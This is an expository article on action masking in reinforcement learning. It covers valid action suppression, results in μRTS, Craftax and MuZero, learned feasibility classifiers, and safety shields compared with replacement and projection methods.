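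A likely reason is that doing nothing is a valid action. Most attempts to harvest are invalid at first, because the worker is in the wrong place or facing the wrong way. An agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing, and one or two early rewards may not be enough to teach it otherwise. Huang and Ontañón also suspect that a penalty of 1 discourages exploration. That penalty gave the worst result, or tied for the worst, on every map.

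Huang and colleagues later trained agents to play the whole game on a 16×16 map, where a single unit's action has about 50 million possible combinations. Masking only the type of action had little effect, but also masking its details, such as the direction of a move or the target of an attack, improved play considerably. The best agent combined the full mask with a better network and more varied training opponents. After 63 hours of training on one machine, it won 91% of its games against 13 other programs, including past competition entries.

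In StarCraft II, the effect of masking depends on the task. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on four small scenarios in which choosing an unavailable action did nothing. Masking was crucial for learning to build soldiers called marines and clearly helped agents collect minerals and gas. It made no difference for picking up scattered minerals or fighting a small enemy force.

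Huang and colleagues suggest that masks have had a smaller effect in StarCraft II because they cover only the choice of function and not its arguments. This may be part of the reason, but the mask was equally incomplete in all four scenarios. The two scenarios in which it helped also depend on actions that are seldom available. To train a marine, for example, the player must first gather resources and build a supply depot and a barracks. By contrast, picking up minerals requires little more than selecting units and moving them.

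### Valid action suppression

Zabounidis and colleagues propose that rarely valid actions are a particular problem because of what they call valid action suppression. They illustrate it with an agent that has to walk right along a corridor until it reaches a staircase, then choose "descend", which is invalid everywhere else.

1. At first the network gives each of its $n$ actions the same probability, $1/n$, in every state, including at the staircase.
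2. The agent explores the corridor and tries "descend" now and then. Nothing happens, and the agent has wasted a turn that it could have used to move right. The update therefore lowers the logit of "descend" in the corridor.
3. The network uses the same weights for every state, and the staircase resembles the rest of the corridor. Its logit for "descend" falls there too, although the agent has never been there.
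4. By the time the agent reaches the staircase, "descend" has become very improbable in the one state that requires it. The agent will probably try something else, so it earns no reward that could reverse the change.

A mask removes "descend" from the options in the corridor, so its logit receives no gradient there and its probability at the staircase does not fall in this way.

The paper turns this account into a theorem about networks that compute each logit as

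$$z_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$$

where $\phi(s)$ is a list of numbers, or features, that describes the state, and $w_a$ is a list of weights for action $a$. Let $s^*$ be a state that the agent has not yet visited and in which $a$ is valid for the first time, such as the staircase. The theorem has two conditions:

- In every state visited so far, $a$ is invalid and worth less than the best valid action, by some positive margin.
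- The features of $s^*$ overlap with those of the visited states. Formally, $\phi(s^*)^\top\,\mathbb{E}[c(s)\,\phi(s)] > 0$, where the average is over visited states and $c(s)$ is the action's probability multiplied by the size of its advantage.

Each update then lowers the logit of $a$ at $s^*$ by the learning rate times this overlap. If $K$ is the sum of these reductions before the agent first reaches $s^*$, the action's probability on arrival satisfies

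$$\pi(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

This follows from the softmax formula. The numerator for $a$ is now $e^{-K}$ times its starting value. The changes to all the logits in a state add up to zero, so the others rise as the logit for $a$ falls, and the denominator never drops below its starting value.

Suppose there are four actions, the updates lower the logit of "descend" by 5 in the corridor, and 80% of each change carries over to the staircase. Then $K$ is 4, and the probability of "descend" on arrival is at most 0.005 instead of 0.25. At a probability of 0.005, the agent would try "descend" about once in every 200 chances at the staircase.

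The second condition is easy to meet. Many networks, including one that Zabounidis and colleagues tested, have features that are never negative, so the overlap is positive whenever the staircase and the corridor activate any of the same features.

The first condition is too weak for the proof. An update lowers an action's logit if the action is worse than the policy's average, but an action can be worse than the best one without being worse than average. Suppose moving right is worth 2, "descend" is worth 1 because it does nothing, and walking into a monster is worth 0. If an untrained agent walks into the monster 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly, its average is 0.3, so the update makes "descend" more probable. The lemma meant to exclude this case has a reversed inequality. The bound holds if the invalid action is worse than average in every visited state, which becomes more likely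 once the agent has learned to avoid the worst valid actions.

The bound is exponential in $K$, although Zabounidis and colleagues also describe the decline as exponential in the number of training steps. $K$ grows more slowly as the action becomes rare, because each reduction is proportional to the action's current probability in the visited states. With plain gradient updates and a constant advantage, the probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates, which is slower than exponential decay but still fast enough to cause problems.

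The theorem may also help explain why the largest penalty did so badly in μRTS. A penalty makes an invalid action's advantage more negative, so each update lowers the action's logit further, including in states where the action is valid. Huang and Ontañón did not measure this effect.

### Suppression and recovery in Craftax

Zabounidis and colleagues looked for suppression in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which 5 to 8 are usually valid. An invalid action does nothing and carries no penalty. The "Descend" action takes the player to the next dungeon floor. It is valid only when the player is on a ladder leading down and has killed eight monsters on the current floor.

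The agents trained with PPO for a billion frames. Without a mask, the probability of "descend" in states where it is valid fell from 0.023 (1 in 43) to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. According to the bound, a $K$ of 5.45 is enough for the fall seen without a mask. The program made about 12,000 updates in those 50 million frames, so an average reduction of less than 0.0005 per update would be enough.

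The same thing happened in a corridor task from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games. Without a mask, the probability of "open door" in states where that action was valid fell from 0.09 to below 0.001.

In Craftax, the unmasked agent's probability of "descend" remained below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. It recovered only after the agent had visited ladders often enough to learn the action's value. By the end of training, most of the difference in return had disappeared. The table compares networks with no memory (PPO-MLP), a recurrent memory (PPO-RNN) and a combination of two newer kinds of memory (PPO-Hybrid). The "descend" measurements come from PPO-Hybrid. Craftax-Classic is a simpler version of the game with 17 actions and a single floor.

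| Network | Craftax, unmasked | Craftax, masked | Craftax-Classic, unmasked | Craftax-Classic, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-MLP | 26.9 | 30.4 | 19.2 | 19.3 |
| PPO-RNN | 36.7 | 38.3 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| PPO-Hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | 19.2 | 18.9 |

In the full game, the mask raised the final return by 13% for the network without memory and by about 4% for the other two. The gain of 1.7 for PPO-Hybrid is not large, given that each setting had only four runs and the masked PPO-Hybrid runs had a standard deviation of 1.3. In the simpler game, the mask made little difference, and masked PPO-Hybrid agents did slightly worse than unmasked ones.

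The mask saved training time. In the MiniHack corridor, PPO-Hybrid agents reached the maximum return of 1 after 63% of training with the mask and after 84% without it.

These gaps are far smaller than the one in μRTS, where masked agents scored 40 and most unmasked agents scored almost nothing. The Craftax agents trained for 2,000 times as many steps, and a random choice in Craftax is valid about 12% to 19% of the time, compared with about 0.35% for a random choice of unit on the largest μRTS map. Some of the unmasked μRTS agents might also have recovered with more training. The two experiments are strong evidence that masks speed up learning when valid actions are scarce, and weaker evidence that they improve the final policy.

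### Entropy bonuses, changing features and badly chosen masks

A designer could try to prevent suppression with an entropy bonus. Zabounidis and colleagues derive a floor below which the bonus should stop the probability from falling:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{r_{\max}}{\beta(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step, $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. In practice this floor can be extremely low. PPO-Hybrid used a $\beta$ of 0.002 and a $\gamma$ of 0.999, so even with a largest reward of only 1 the floor is $e^{-500{,}000}$. The collapse of "descend" in Craftax happened with this bonus switched on. A larger bonus would give more protection, but it would also keep the agent trying invalid actions in every state. A mask avoids this trade-off because the agent can explore freely among the valid actions.

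The theorem also assumes that features stay fixed, but a real network changes them as it learns. In unmasked agents, the correlation between features in states where "descend" is valid and features in states where it is invalid fell to about 0.3. The network had begun to distinguish the two kinds of state, which weakens the link that causes suppression. The theorem therefore describes the early decline better than the later behavior, and it does not cover the recovery. In masked agents, the correlation stayed between about 0.8 and 1, which becomes a problem if the mask is later removed.

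Masks do not stop an agent from abandoning valid actions that are rarely useful. OpenAI gave OpenAI Five control of new actions gradually during development, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the agent might quickly learn never to take a new action and then fail to discover the few situations in which it would have helped. A mask that checks only availability can't prevent this, because the action is available but usually a poor choice.

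Kanervisto and colleagues use the term action space shaping for changes to a game's original controls that are meant to make learning easier. One such change is to remove an action altogether, which is equivalent to masking it in every state. Unlike a mask based on the game's rules, this can remove useful actions.

An experiment in the shooting game Doom compared four sets of buttons. The smallest let the agent only move forward, turn left and, in the combat scenario, attack. The largest also let it turn right, back up and step sideways. In the harder scenarios, agents with more buttons did better. An agent that can only turn left can still face any direction, but it takes longer to face right.

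Removing actions made no clear difference on average across a group of Atari games. In the driving game Enduro, however, agents with all 18 joystick and button combinations outperformed agents with only the nine the game needs, even though the extra ones add no new moves.

In other games, agents did better with a smaller set of actions. Agents in Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional platform game, learned more slowly when they could move backward, probably because random exploration kept undoing their progress. In StarCraft II, restricting agents to the necessary functions helped them learn to collect minerals and gas much faster, and it raised the final number of marines they built.

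Kanervisto and colleagues recommend starting with only the necessary actions and adding the others back once the agent can learn the task. The designer can then find out whether an action that seemed unnecessary was useful.

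## What an agent trained under a mask does not learn

A mask can speed up training, but an excluded action's logit gets no gradient, so the agent may not learn that the action is invalid. It may then fail if the mask is removed. However, some learning methods do teach validity despite a mask, and some agents keep much of their skill without one.

### How an excluded action's logit changes anyway

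An excluded action's logit can still change, because the network uses the same weights in states where the action is permitted. For the car near its exit, moving right is a good choice whenever the right-hand lane is free, so training raises that action's logit near exits. When another vehicle is alongside, the mask excludes the move, and nothing in training lowers the logit. Unless something else in training leads the network to distinguish the two situations, it will assign a high logit to moving right in both.

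Zabounidis and colleagues found that during the first 200 million frames of masked training in Craftax, the network gave "descend" a probability of 0.3 to 0.5, before the mask was applied, in states where the action was invalid. The probability started at 0.023, so training had raised it more than tenfold, which is the reverse of valid action suppression.

### How MuZero learns which moves are legal

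A network can learn which actions are valid under a mask if the mask shapes the target it is trained to predict but does not change its output. MuZero, a DeepMind program for board games and Atari games, works this way. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, compare it with its predecessor AlphaZero, which had the rules of each game and used them to mask illegal moves at every position in its search. MuZero searches with a learned model instead of the rules, so it masks illegal moves only at the root of the search. The root is the actual position on the board, and it is the only position where MuZero can get the legal moves from the game.

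According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, MuZero can do without masks deeper in the search because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. The training procedure explains why:

1. The search explores moves from the root and counts its visits to each. Illegal moves get none.
2. The share of visits each move received becomes the target for the network's policy.
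3. The loss compares this target with the network's probabilities for all moves, including illegal ones. Each logit changes in proportion to the target minus the current probability, so an illegal move's logit falls for as long as the move has any probability left.

In the earlier example with four equally scored actions, suppose the target is one third each for A, B and D and zero for C. The logits then change in proportion to [0.083, 0.083, -0.25, 0.083]. The average naive update in that example is the same, so naive masking can also teach a network to avoid excluded actions, though only by accident.

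MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, but it learns the rules imperfectly. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained their own versions and decoded the positions the model predicted during search. In Gomoku, where the aim is to get five stones in a row, some of these positions had a stone placed on an occupied point, and others came after the game had ended. The decoded boards were blurry for such positions, which had not appeared in training.

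MuZero still played well. Its value estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game, and the search averages many estimates, so their errors partly cancel. Illegal moves inside the search are also only hypothetical, and the mask at the root ensures that the move actually played is legal. MuZero is good evidence that a network can learn legality from data, but it always plays with a mask at the root.

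*Assessing Policy, Loss and Planning Combinations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a planner that predicts a mask for every position in its search. Because some predictions are wrong, the planner penalizes moves it predicts to be illegal instead of excluding them. The penalty is moderate, such as the lowest reward in the game, and affects only which move the search tries next, not its estimate of a position's value.

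### Removing the mask in μRTS

Huang and Ontañón trained agents under a mask in μRTS, then tested them without it. An agent that chose a square that held none of its own units wasted the turn.

| Map | Return with mask | Return without mask | Wasted unit choices per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 81 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 137 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 166 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 151 |

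The agents clearly depended on the mask, but they had also learned something about where their units were. On the largest map, they chose one of their own units on about 49 of an episode's 200 turns, while random choice would do so less than once. This is probably because training raises the logit of whichever unit is worth commanding, which puts it above the logits of the excluded squares as well as that of the other permitted square. The agent finds its worker because commanding it earns reward, without ever learning that empty squares are invalid.

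The mask had covered only the choice of units, so the agents had already learned to choose the type and direction of an action without it.

On the three larger maps, agents trained with a mask did far better after its removal than agents trained with penalties. On the smallest map, however, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 scored 40, compared with 33.5 for the masked agents after removal, so the advantage is not general, as Huang and Ontañón present it to be.

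In the 2023 comparison of update rules, masked agents kept much less skill in the same game, earning nothing on three of the four maps after the mask was removed. Naively masked agents kept far more, as expected if the naive update had pushed down the logits of excluded actions. So it is uncertain how much skill a masked agent retains, even in μRTS.

### The collapse in Craftax

Zabounidis and colleagues found that agents trained only with a mask performed far worse without it. In Craftax, their returns were 30.4 to 45.6 with the true mask but -0.9 without it. In the MiniHack corridor, returns fell from between 0.9 and 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3.

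The paper's appendix shows that the agents in this test were supposed to use a mask predicted by a classifier, a part of the network trained to recognise valid actions. The main text describes the test as removing the mask. The masked-only agents had no such classifier, and Zabounidis and colleagues give this in the appendix as the reason for the agents' collapse. They do not explain what the program used in place of the missing predictions.

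The score suggests that the replacement did more harm than having no mask. All three kinds of network scored -0.9, with almost no variation between runs. Invalid actions carry no penalty, but each lost health point subtracts 0.1, so an agent gets -0.9 if it achieves nothing and loses nine health points. An agent that had only lost its mask would waste many turns on actions like "descend", but it would probably still gather wood or find water now and then, so the replacement may have blocked useful actions.

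The two results are therefore not comparable and don't conflict. Huang and Ontañón removed a partial mask and let the agent choose freely, while Zabounidis and colleagues replaced a complete mask with predictions from a classifier that the agent did not have. The high probability of "descend" in the wrong places suggests that simply removing the mask in Craftax would also hurt performance, but the figure of -0.9 does not measure that effect.

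### Removing a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports an experiment in which some agents lost a safety mask during training. The agents moved around six small grid worlds while avoiding obstacles or other robots, and a shield, implemented as a mask, excluded actions that could lead to a forbidden state. Some agents kept the shield for all 5,000 training episodes. For others, it was removed after the first 1,000, either suddenly or by applying it less and less often. The table shows the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over the six tasks.

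| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept | 0 | 0 |

Agents whose shield was removed suddenly ended up with about half as many violations as agents that had never had one. Gradual removal nearly eliminated violations. It let the agents try a few forbidden actions and learn from the negative rewards while the shield still prevented most accidents. Unlike the μRTS agents, these agents kept learning after the shield was removed, so their results don't show what they knew at that moment.

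*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found the opposite in a version of the game Snake, where the agent tries to make a rival snake crash without crashing itself. When the agents played without a shield, the one trained without a shield did best. It outperformed even agents that had lost 100 points for each action the shield blocked, so the penalty did not make up for their lack of experience with crashing.

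These results can be explained by what the agents trained without protection had learned. In μRTS, most of them never learned the task. In several of the grid worlds, rewards were so rare that unshielded agents also struggled to find any. An agent trained under a mask can easily outperform agents like these, even after the mask is removed. In Snake, the unshielded agent had learned both to play and to avoid crashing, so the shielded agents' lack of experience put them at a disadvantage.

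An agent can depend on its mask without harm if the mask stays on after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) makes this point about filters that correct unsafe actions. An agent may come to rely on its filter, but the paper assumes the filter will remain in use. But a true mask isn't always available after training. For example, a simulator can check whether a robot's next action is valid, while the real robot may have no way to do so.

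### Predicting the mask

Zabounidis and colleagues propose training the agent to predict the mask. They add a feasibility classifier to the network, with one output per action that estimates the probability that the action is valid. The classifier uses the same features as the policy. During training, the true mask restricts the agent and provides the labels for the classifier. After training, the agent can build a predicted mask by permitting every action whose estimated probability is above 0.5.

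Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that a network trained under a mask gets no signal to distinguish valid from invalid states. A classifier that shares the network's features is meant to supply this signal, because its errors also change those features. Adding the classifier lowered the correlation between features in valid and invalid states from roughly 0.8 or higher under a mask alone to about 0.4.

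The correlation is only indirect evidence for this. If one of 256 features indicated a ladder and the rest were the same in both kinds of state, the correlation would be close to 1, yet a classifier could separate the states perfectly. A better test would be to freeze a masked agent's features and measure how well a simple classifier predicts validity from them. The size of the effect is also unclear, since in a separate appendix experiment covering early training, the correlation for "descend" was 0.75 to 0.85 without a classifier and 0.65 to 0.7 with one.

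Most actions in Craftax are invalid most of the time, so a classifier that called everything invalid would be right for 81% to 88% of actions. Zabounidis and colleagues tried two ways to keep the classifier from settling for easy answers like this. One, called focal loss, gives little weight to predictions that are already confident and correct. It treats all actions alike, though, and a mistake matters only if it changes what the agent does. Their own method, KL-balanced loss, therefore also weights each action by

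$$w_a(s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\left|\log \pi_{\text{true}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{pred}}(a \mid s)\right|$$

where $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is the policy under the true mask and $\pi_{\text{pred}}$ is the policy under the predicted one. To keep the logarithms finite, excluded actions get a logit of -20 instead of minus infinity. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks an action that the agent would choose half the time. Its probability falls from 0.5 to about two in a billion, which gives a weight of about 10. Wrongly blocking an action that the agent would choose once in a thousand times gives a weight of about 0.013. The first mistake therefore counts roughly 700 times as much as the second. (The program then rescales the weights in each state to add up to 1.)

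The table shows returns in Craftax for the same three networks as before. All the agents with a classifier trained under the true mask.

| Network | Trained without a mask | KL-balanced, true mask | KL-balanced, predicted mask | Focal loss, predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-MLP | 26.9 | 28.7 | 28.6 | 13.7 |
| PPO-RNN | 36.7 | 38.1 | 36.4 | 27.5 |
| PPO-Hybrid | 43.9 | 48.8 | 43.2 | 21.2 |

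The weighting clearly helps, since KL-balanced agents did much better than focal-loss agents with predicted masks. An agent that scored 48.8 with true masks scored 43.2 with predicted ones, a drop of about 11%. Zabounidis and colleagues report a drop of 2% because they compare 43.2 with 43.9, the score of an agent trained without a mask. That comparison shows whether masked training with a classifier produces a better agent for use without a true mask. It did not for PPO-Hybrid or PPO-RNN. PPO-MLP gained 1.7 points, but its results varied too much between runs for this to mean much.

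The drop in return may be smaller than 11%, since returns with predicted and true masks were within 5% of each other in another experiment at the same setting. Masked training did not produce a better classifier than unmasked training with the same classification loss. It mainly helped agents learn faster early on, and the unmasked agents with a classifier caught up by about 400 million frames.

Zabounidis and colleagues also report that the classifier improves play with the true mask, from 45.6 to 48.8 for PPO-Hybrid. They write that the pattern holds for every network, but the other two networks did slightly worse with a classifier than with a mask alone.

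The classifier judged about 99% of actions correctly, but it had to judge 43 actions in every state, so it would still make an error in roughly two states out of five if the errors are spread out. Most errors only waste a turn. Wrongly blocking "descend" on a ladder is worse, because the agent then cannot leave the floor. Overall accuracy hardly reflects this error because "descend" is rarely valid.

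### Learning a mask from failed attempts

The feasibility classifier needs a true mask during training. An older method, action elimination, starts without one and learns from the agent's mistakes. *Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues, 2018) applied it to Zork, a text adventure in which the player types commands. After a useless command, the game prints a message such as "There are no trees to climb". The program turns these messages into an elimination signal, which is 1 if the action was useless and 0 otherwise.

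One network learns action values by Q-learning while another learns to predict the elimination signal. The program excludes an action only when it is confident that the action is useless:

$$\hat{\theta}_a^\top x(s) - \sqrt{\beta\, x(s)^\top V_a^{-1} x(s)} > \ell$$

$x(s)$ holds the state's features, $\hat{\theta}_a^\top x(s)$ is the predicted signal for action $a$, and $\ell$ is a threshold. The square root is a margin of error, which a larger $\beta$ widens. The matrix $V_a$ summarises the states in which the agent has already tried the action, so the margin shrinks as the agent tries the action in similar states. An action the agent has never tried has a wide margin and stays available.

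Zahavy and colleagues prove that if the expected signal is a linear function of the features and the margin is wide enough, then with high probability the program never eliminates a valid action and Q-learning converges to the correct values for valid actions. The agent also tries each invalid action only a limited number of times. With their settings of $\beta = 0.5$ and $\ell = 0.6$ and a signal that is always right, the limit works out to 13 attempts. However, the guarantee does not strictly apply to the agents they tested, because the proof requires $\beta$ to follow a particular formula, and the experiments used a fixed value and features that a neural network was still learning.

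In a Zork quest with 215 actions, the agent did about as well as one restricted to 35 hand-picked actions. In the full game, it scored 39 of 350 points with a set of 131 actions and 16 with a set of 1,227. These were the best results at the time, though the agent was still far from finishing the game. Earlier programs with roughly 150 and 500 actions had scored 13.5 and 8.8.

### Learning the symbols that a mask needs

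Sometimes the designers know the rule for valid actions but the program cannot apply it, because the rule refers to facts that the agent must first recognise. In Sudoku, a number may go in a cell only if it does not already appear in the same row or column. A program that sees the board as a picture of handwritten digits has to read them before it can check this. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to recognise such facts while the agent learns to play:

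1. Before training, the designers write down constraints on what a board can look like, such as that no cell holds two numbers. A program compiles these into a probabilistic circuit, which gives zero probability to any description of the board that breaks them.
2. A neural network looks at the picture and sets the circuit's remaining probabilities. The program then takes the most probable description of the board.
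3. The program checks each action's precondition against that description. Actions that fail get a zero in the mask, and the agent chooses from the rest.
4. After the move, the program receives a single label stating whether the move broke a constraint. It uses these labels to correct the recognition network at regular intervals.

The digits don't need labels. One label can also teach the network about several actions, because their preconditions share facts. When Han and colleagues trained on a single failed move, their method lowered the probability of four related actions, while a cost-based method lowered only the probability of the action that had failed.

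The tests covered 16 tasks involving Sudoku, graph colouring and placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The method had the highest reward, or tied for it, on every task. It also had the lowest share of training episodes with a violation, between 0.1% and 6.1%. On the 5×5 picture version of Sudoku, 2.5% of its episodes had a violation, compared with 100% for ordinary PPO and 53.7% for the best competing method. Replacing the circuit with an ordinary neural network made learning highly unstable, which suggests that the built-in constraints are important.

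The method requires designers who know the preconditions and constraints, and a way to detect violations. The circuit can grow exponentially with the number of facts and constraints, though the program has to compile it only once. The 5×5 picture task already has 125 facts and 782 clauses. Most violations happen early in training, when the recognition network still misclassifies parts of the board and the mask lets invalid moves through. These mistakes lose a few games in a puzzle, but a robot learning the same way would make them with real objects.

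## Masking, replacing and projecting actions

A mask restricts which actions the agent can choose from before it chooses. A program can also let the agent propose any action and then change it if it is unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues divide methods with hard safety guarantees into masking, replacement and projection, and tested all three on the same tasks.

### Three ways to prevent one forbidden move

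With masking, the agent samples its action from the masked policy $\pi_m(a \mid s)$, so it never proposes an excluded one.

With replacement, the agent proposes an action $a$ from its ordinary policy, and the program substitutes another if $a$ is outside the permitted set:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } m(s,a) = 1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function $\psi$ either picks a permitted action at random or returns a fallback, such as braking. Projection instead executes the permitted action closest to the proposal:

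$$a_{\text{exec}} = \underset{\hat a:\; m(s,\hat a) = 1}{\arg\min}\; \text{dist}(a, \hat a)$$

Masking discrete actions requires checking every action at every step. Replacing unsafe actions with a fallback requires checking only the action the agent proposes, so it still works when computing the whole permitted set would take too long. Projection requires solving an optimisation problem whenever the proposed action is unsafe, and it needs a measure of distance between actions. Steering angles have an obvious one, but a list of discrete actions may not.

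The policy favors moving right because the car is near its exit, but another vehicle is alongside. The table shows how often the car would take each action under each method. Projection here treats keeping the lane as the closest permitted action to moving right.

| Action | Unrestricted policy | Masking | Random replacement | Braking as fallback | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
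| Move left | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Move right | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

All four methods prevent the move, but they change how the agent explores in different ways. Under masking, keeping the lane remains 2.7 times as likely as moving left. Random replacement cuts that ratio to 1.5, so the agent explores more and uses less of what it has learned. With a fixed fallback, the car brakes almost three times out of four, although its policy chooses braking only one time in five.

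With continuous actions, projection concentrates actions on the boundary of the permitted set. Suppose steering ranges from -1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and a vehicle alongside makes anything above 0.2 unsafe. If an untrained agent proposes all values equally often, 40% of its proposals are unsafe, and projection changes each of them to 0.2. On 40% of its steps, the car therefore steers as far towards the other vehicle as the limit allows. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, executing actions on the boundary often left a small permitted set at the next step, and a few unsafe proposals in a row could shrink it quickly.

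For masking with continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues squeeze the full range of actions into the permitted range:

$$\tilde a = (a - a_{\min})\,\frac{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}} + p_{\min}$$

Here $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ are the limits of the full range, and $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$ those of the permitted range. With several action dimensions, the formula applies to each separately, so the permitted set has to be a box. The box must also have the same centre as the full range. The car's safe range of -1 to 0.2 therefore has to shrink to -0.2 to 0.2. A proposal of 0.8 becomes 0.16, which is safe, but full left becomes -0.2 even though the left lane is free. (More flexible shapes, such as zonotopes, can fit the safe set more closely.)

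### Shields as masks and as replacements

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, introduced shields to reinforcement learning. They adapted an earlier idea from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. One of their examples is a hot-water tank whose controller opens and closes an inlet valve:

1. The designers write a safety specification in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must always or never happen. The tank must stay above 0 litres and below 100, and the valve must hold each new setting for at least three seconds.
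2. They add a rough model of the tank. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out.
3. A program combines the two into a game between the controller and the environment, which has 602 states in this case. It finds every state from which the controller can avoid a violation whatever the water does.
4. In each state, the shield permits only the actions that are certain to lead to another of these states.

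The resulting shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it could let 3 litres drain away.

The same computation yields two kinds of shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, so it is a mask. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent chose and overwrites unsafe ones, so it is a replacement method. It can protect an agent that has already been trained, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

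Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions, and the post-posed shield takes the first safe one. If the agent ranks all its actions by estimated value, the result is the same as choosing the highest-valued action under a mask. In one of their grid worlds, where a robot had to avoid another robot, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment for unsafe ones found the best path.

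Current software often uses the preemptive form. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that computes the risk of every action in every state and gives the agent a mask at each training step. The designer sets the highest acceptable risk, such as 0.01 or 0.001, and this limit determines how far the agent must stay from hazards like lava.

"Pre-shield" and "post-shield" can also refer to when the shield is added. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), a pre-shield is present during training and a post-shield is added afterwards. Agents with pre-shields did better, possibly because the others had learned strategies that relied on actions the shield later blocked. This result favours training with the shield in place, but it does not show whether masking or replacement is better.

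### What the agent should learn from

When a program changes an action, it also has to decide what to record for learning. Suppose the agent proposes moving right and the program makes it brake. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options:

- **Proposed action:** record "move right" with the reward that braking earned.
- **Proposed action with penalty:** record the same, but subtract a penalty from the reward.
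- **Executed action:** record "brake" with its reward.
- **Both:** record "move right" with the penalty and "brake" with its ordinary reward.

The first option, which they call "naive", is different from naive masking. Naive masking is closer to the third option because it treats an executed action as a sample from the unrestricted policy.

PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so the actions it learns from should come from its current policy. The proposed action meets this requirement. The replacement then becomes part of the environment, in which "move right" has the effect of braking when the lane is occupied. Alshiekh and colleagues add that the rule for choosing a replacement must stay constant over time, because otherwise the environment would change as the agent learned.

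Recording the executed action breaks PPO's assumption that recorded actions are sampled from the policy. With braking as the fallback, the car brakes 73% of the time, even though its policy gives braking a probability of 20%. Even if every action earned a return of 1, a basic policy gradient update would raise the logit for braking by an average of 0.53 (before multiplying by the learning rate).

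An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn an action's value regardless of why the agent took it, so it is better to train it on the executed action. But the agent then learns nothing about the action it proposed and may keep proposing it. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either punishing the unsafe proposal or giving it the reward earned by the replacement action, though the second option gives the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Neither option guarantees a safe policy, so the shield has to stay on after training.

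A shield can also reject unsafe actions and have the agent resample until it proposes a safe one. This produces the same action probabilities as a mask but can be very slow. An untrained agent on the largest μRTS map would need 288 attempts on average to pick one of its two units. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, point out that programs with such shields commonly compute the update from the unrestricted policy, as naive masking does, and may therefore settle on a worse policy even with perfect safety information. They propose using the renormalised probabilities in the gradient too. They conclude that the agent will then converge to an optimal policy, but the policy gradient theorem they rely on does not rule out convergence to a local optimum.

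With a discrete mask, the proposed and executed actions are identical, so the problem does not arise if the update uses the masked probabilities. The box mask rescales almost every action, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that recording the rescaled action makes learning inconsistent.

### The pendulum and quadrotor benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated control tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum, and holding a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) steady in a two-dimensional world with random disturbances. They used five algorithms: PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), and TD3 and SAC, two off-policy algorithms for continuous actions. They trained each combination ten times and used the same set of safe states for all methods.

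None of the protected agents violated the safety limits. After training on the quadrotor, unprotected agents with continuous actions had violation rates of 94% to 96%. On the pendulum, most agents performed about equally well, so the quadrotor is the more informative test. The table gives average quadrotor rewards for agents that learned from the proposed action without a penalty. Values closer to zero are better.

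| Algorithm | Type of action | Masking | Random replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Continuous | -0.16 | -0.19 | -0.25 |
| PPO | Continuous | -0.43 | -0.39 | -0.31 |
| PPO | Discrete | -0.25 | -0.13 | -0.34 |
| DQN | Discrete | -0.15 | -0.05 | -0.09 |

Replacement did best on average across the five algorithms. Krasowski and colleagues recommend it for continuous actions and advise against projection unless the designers already have a suitable optimisation problem. Small numerical errors sometimes left their projection method without a solution, in which case it needed a backup.

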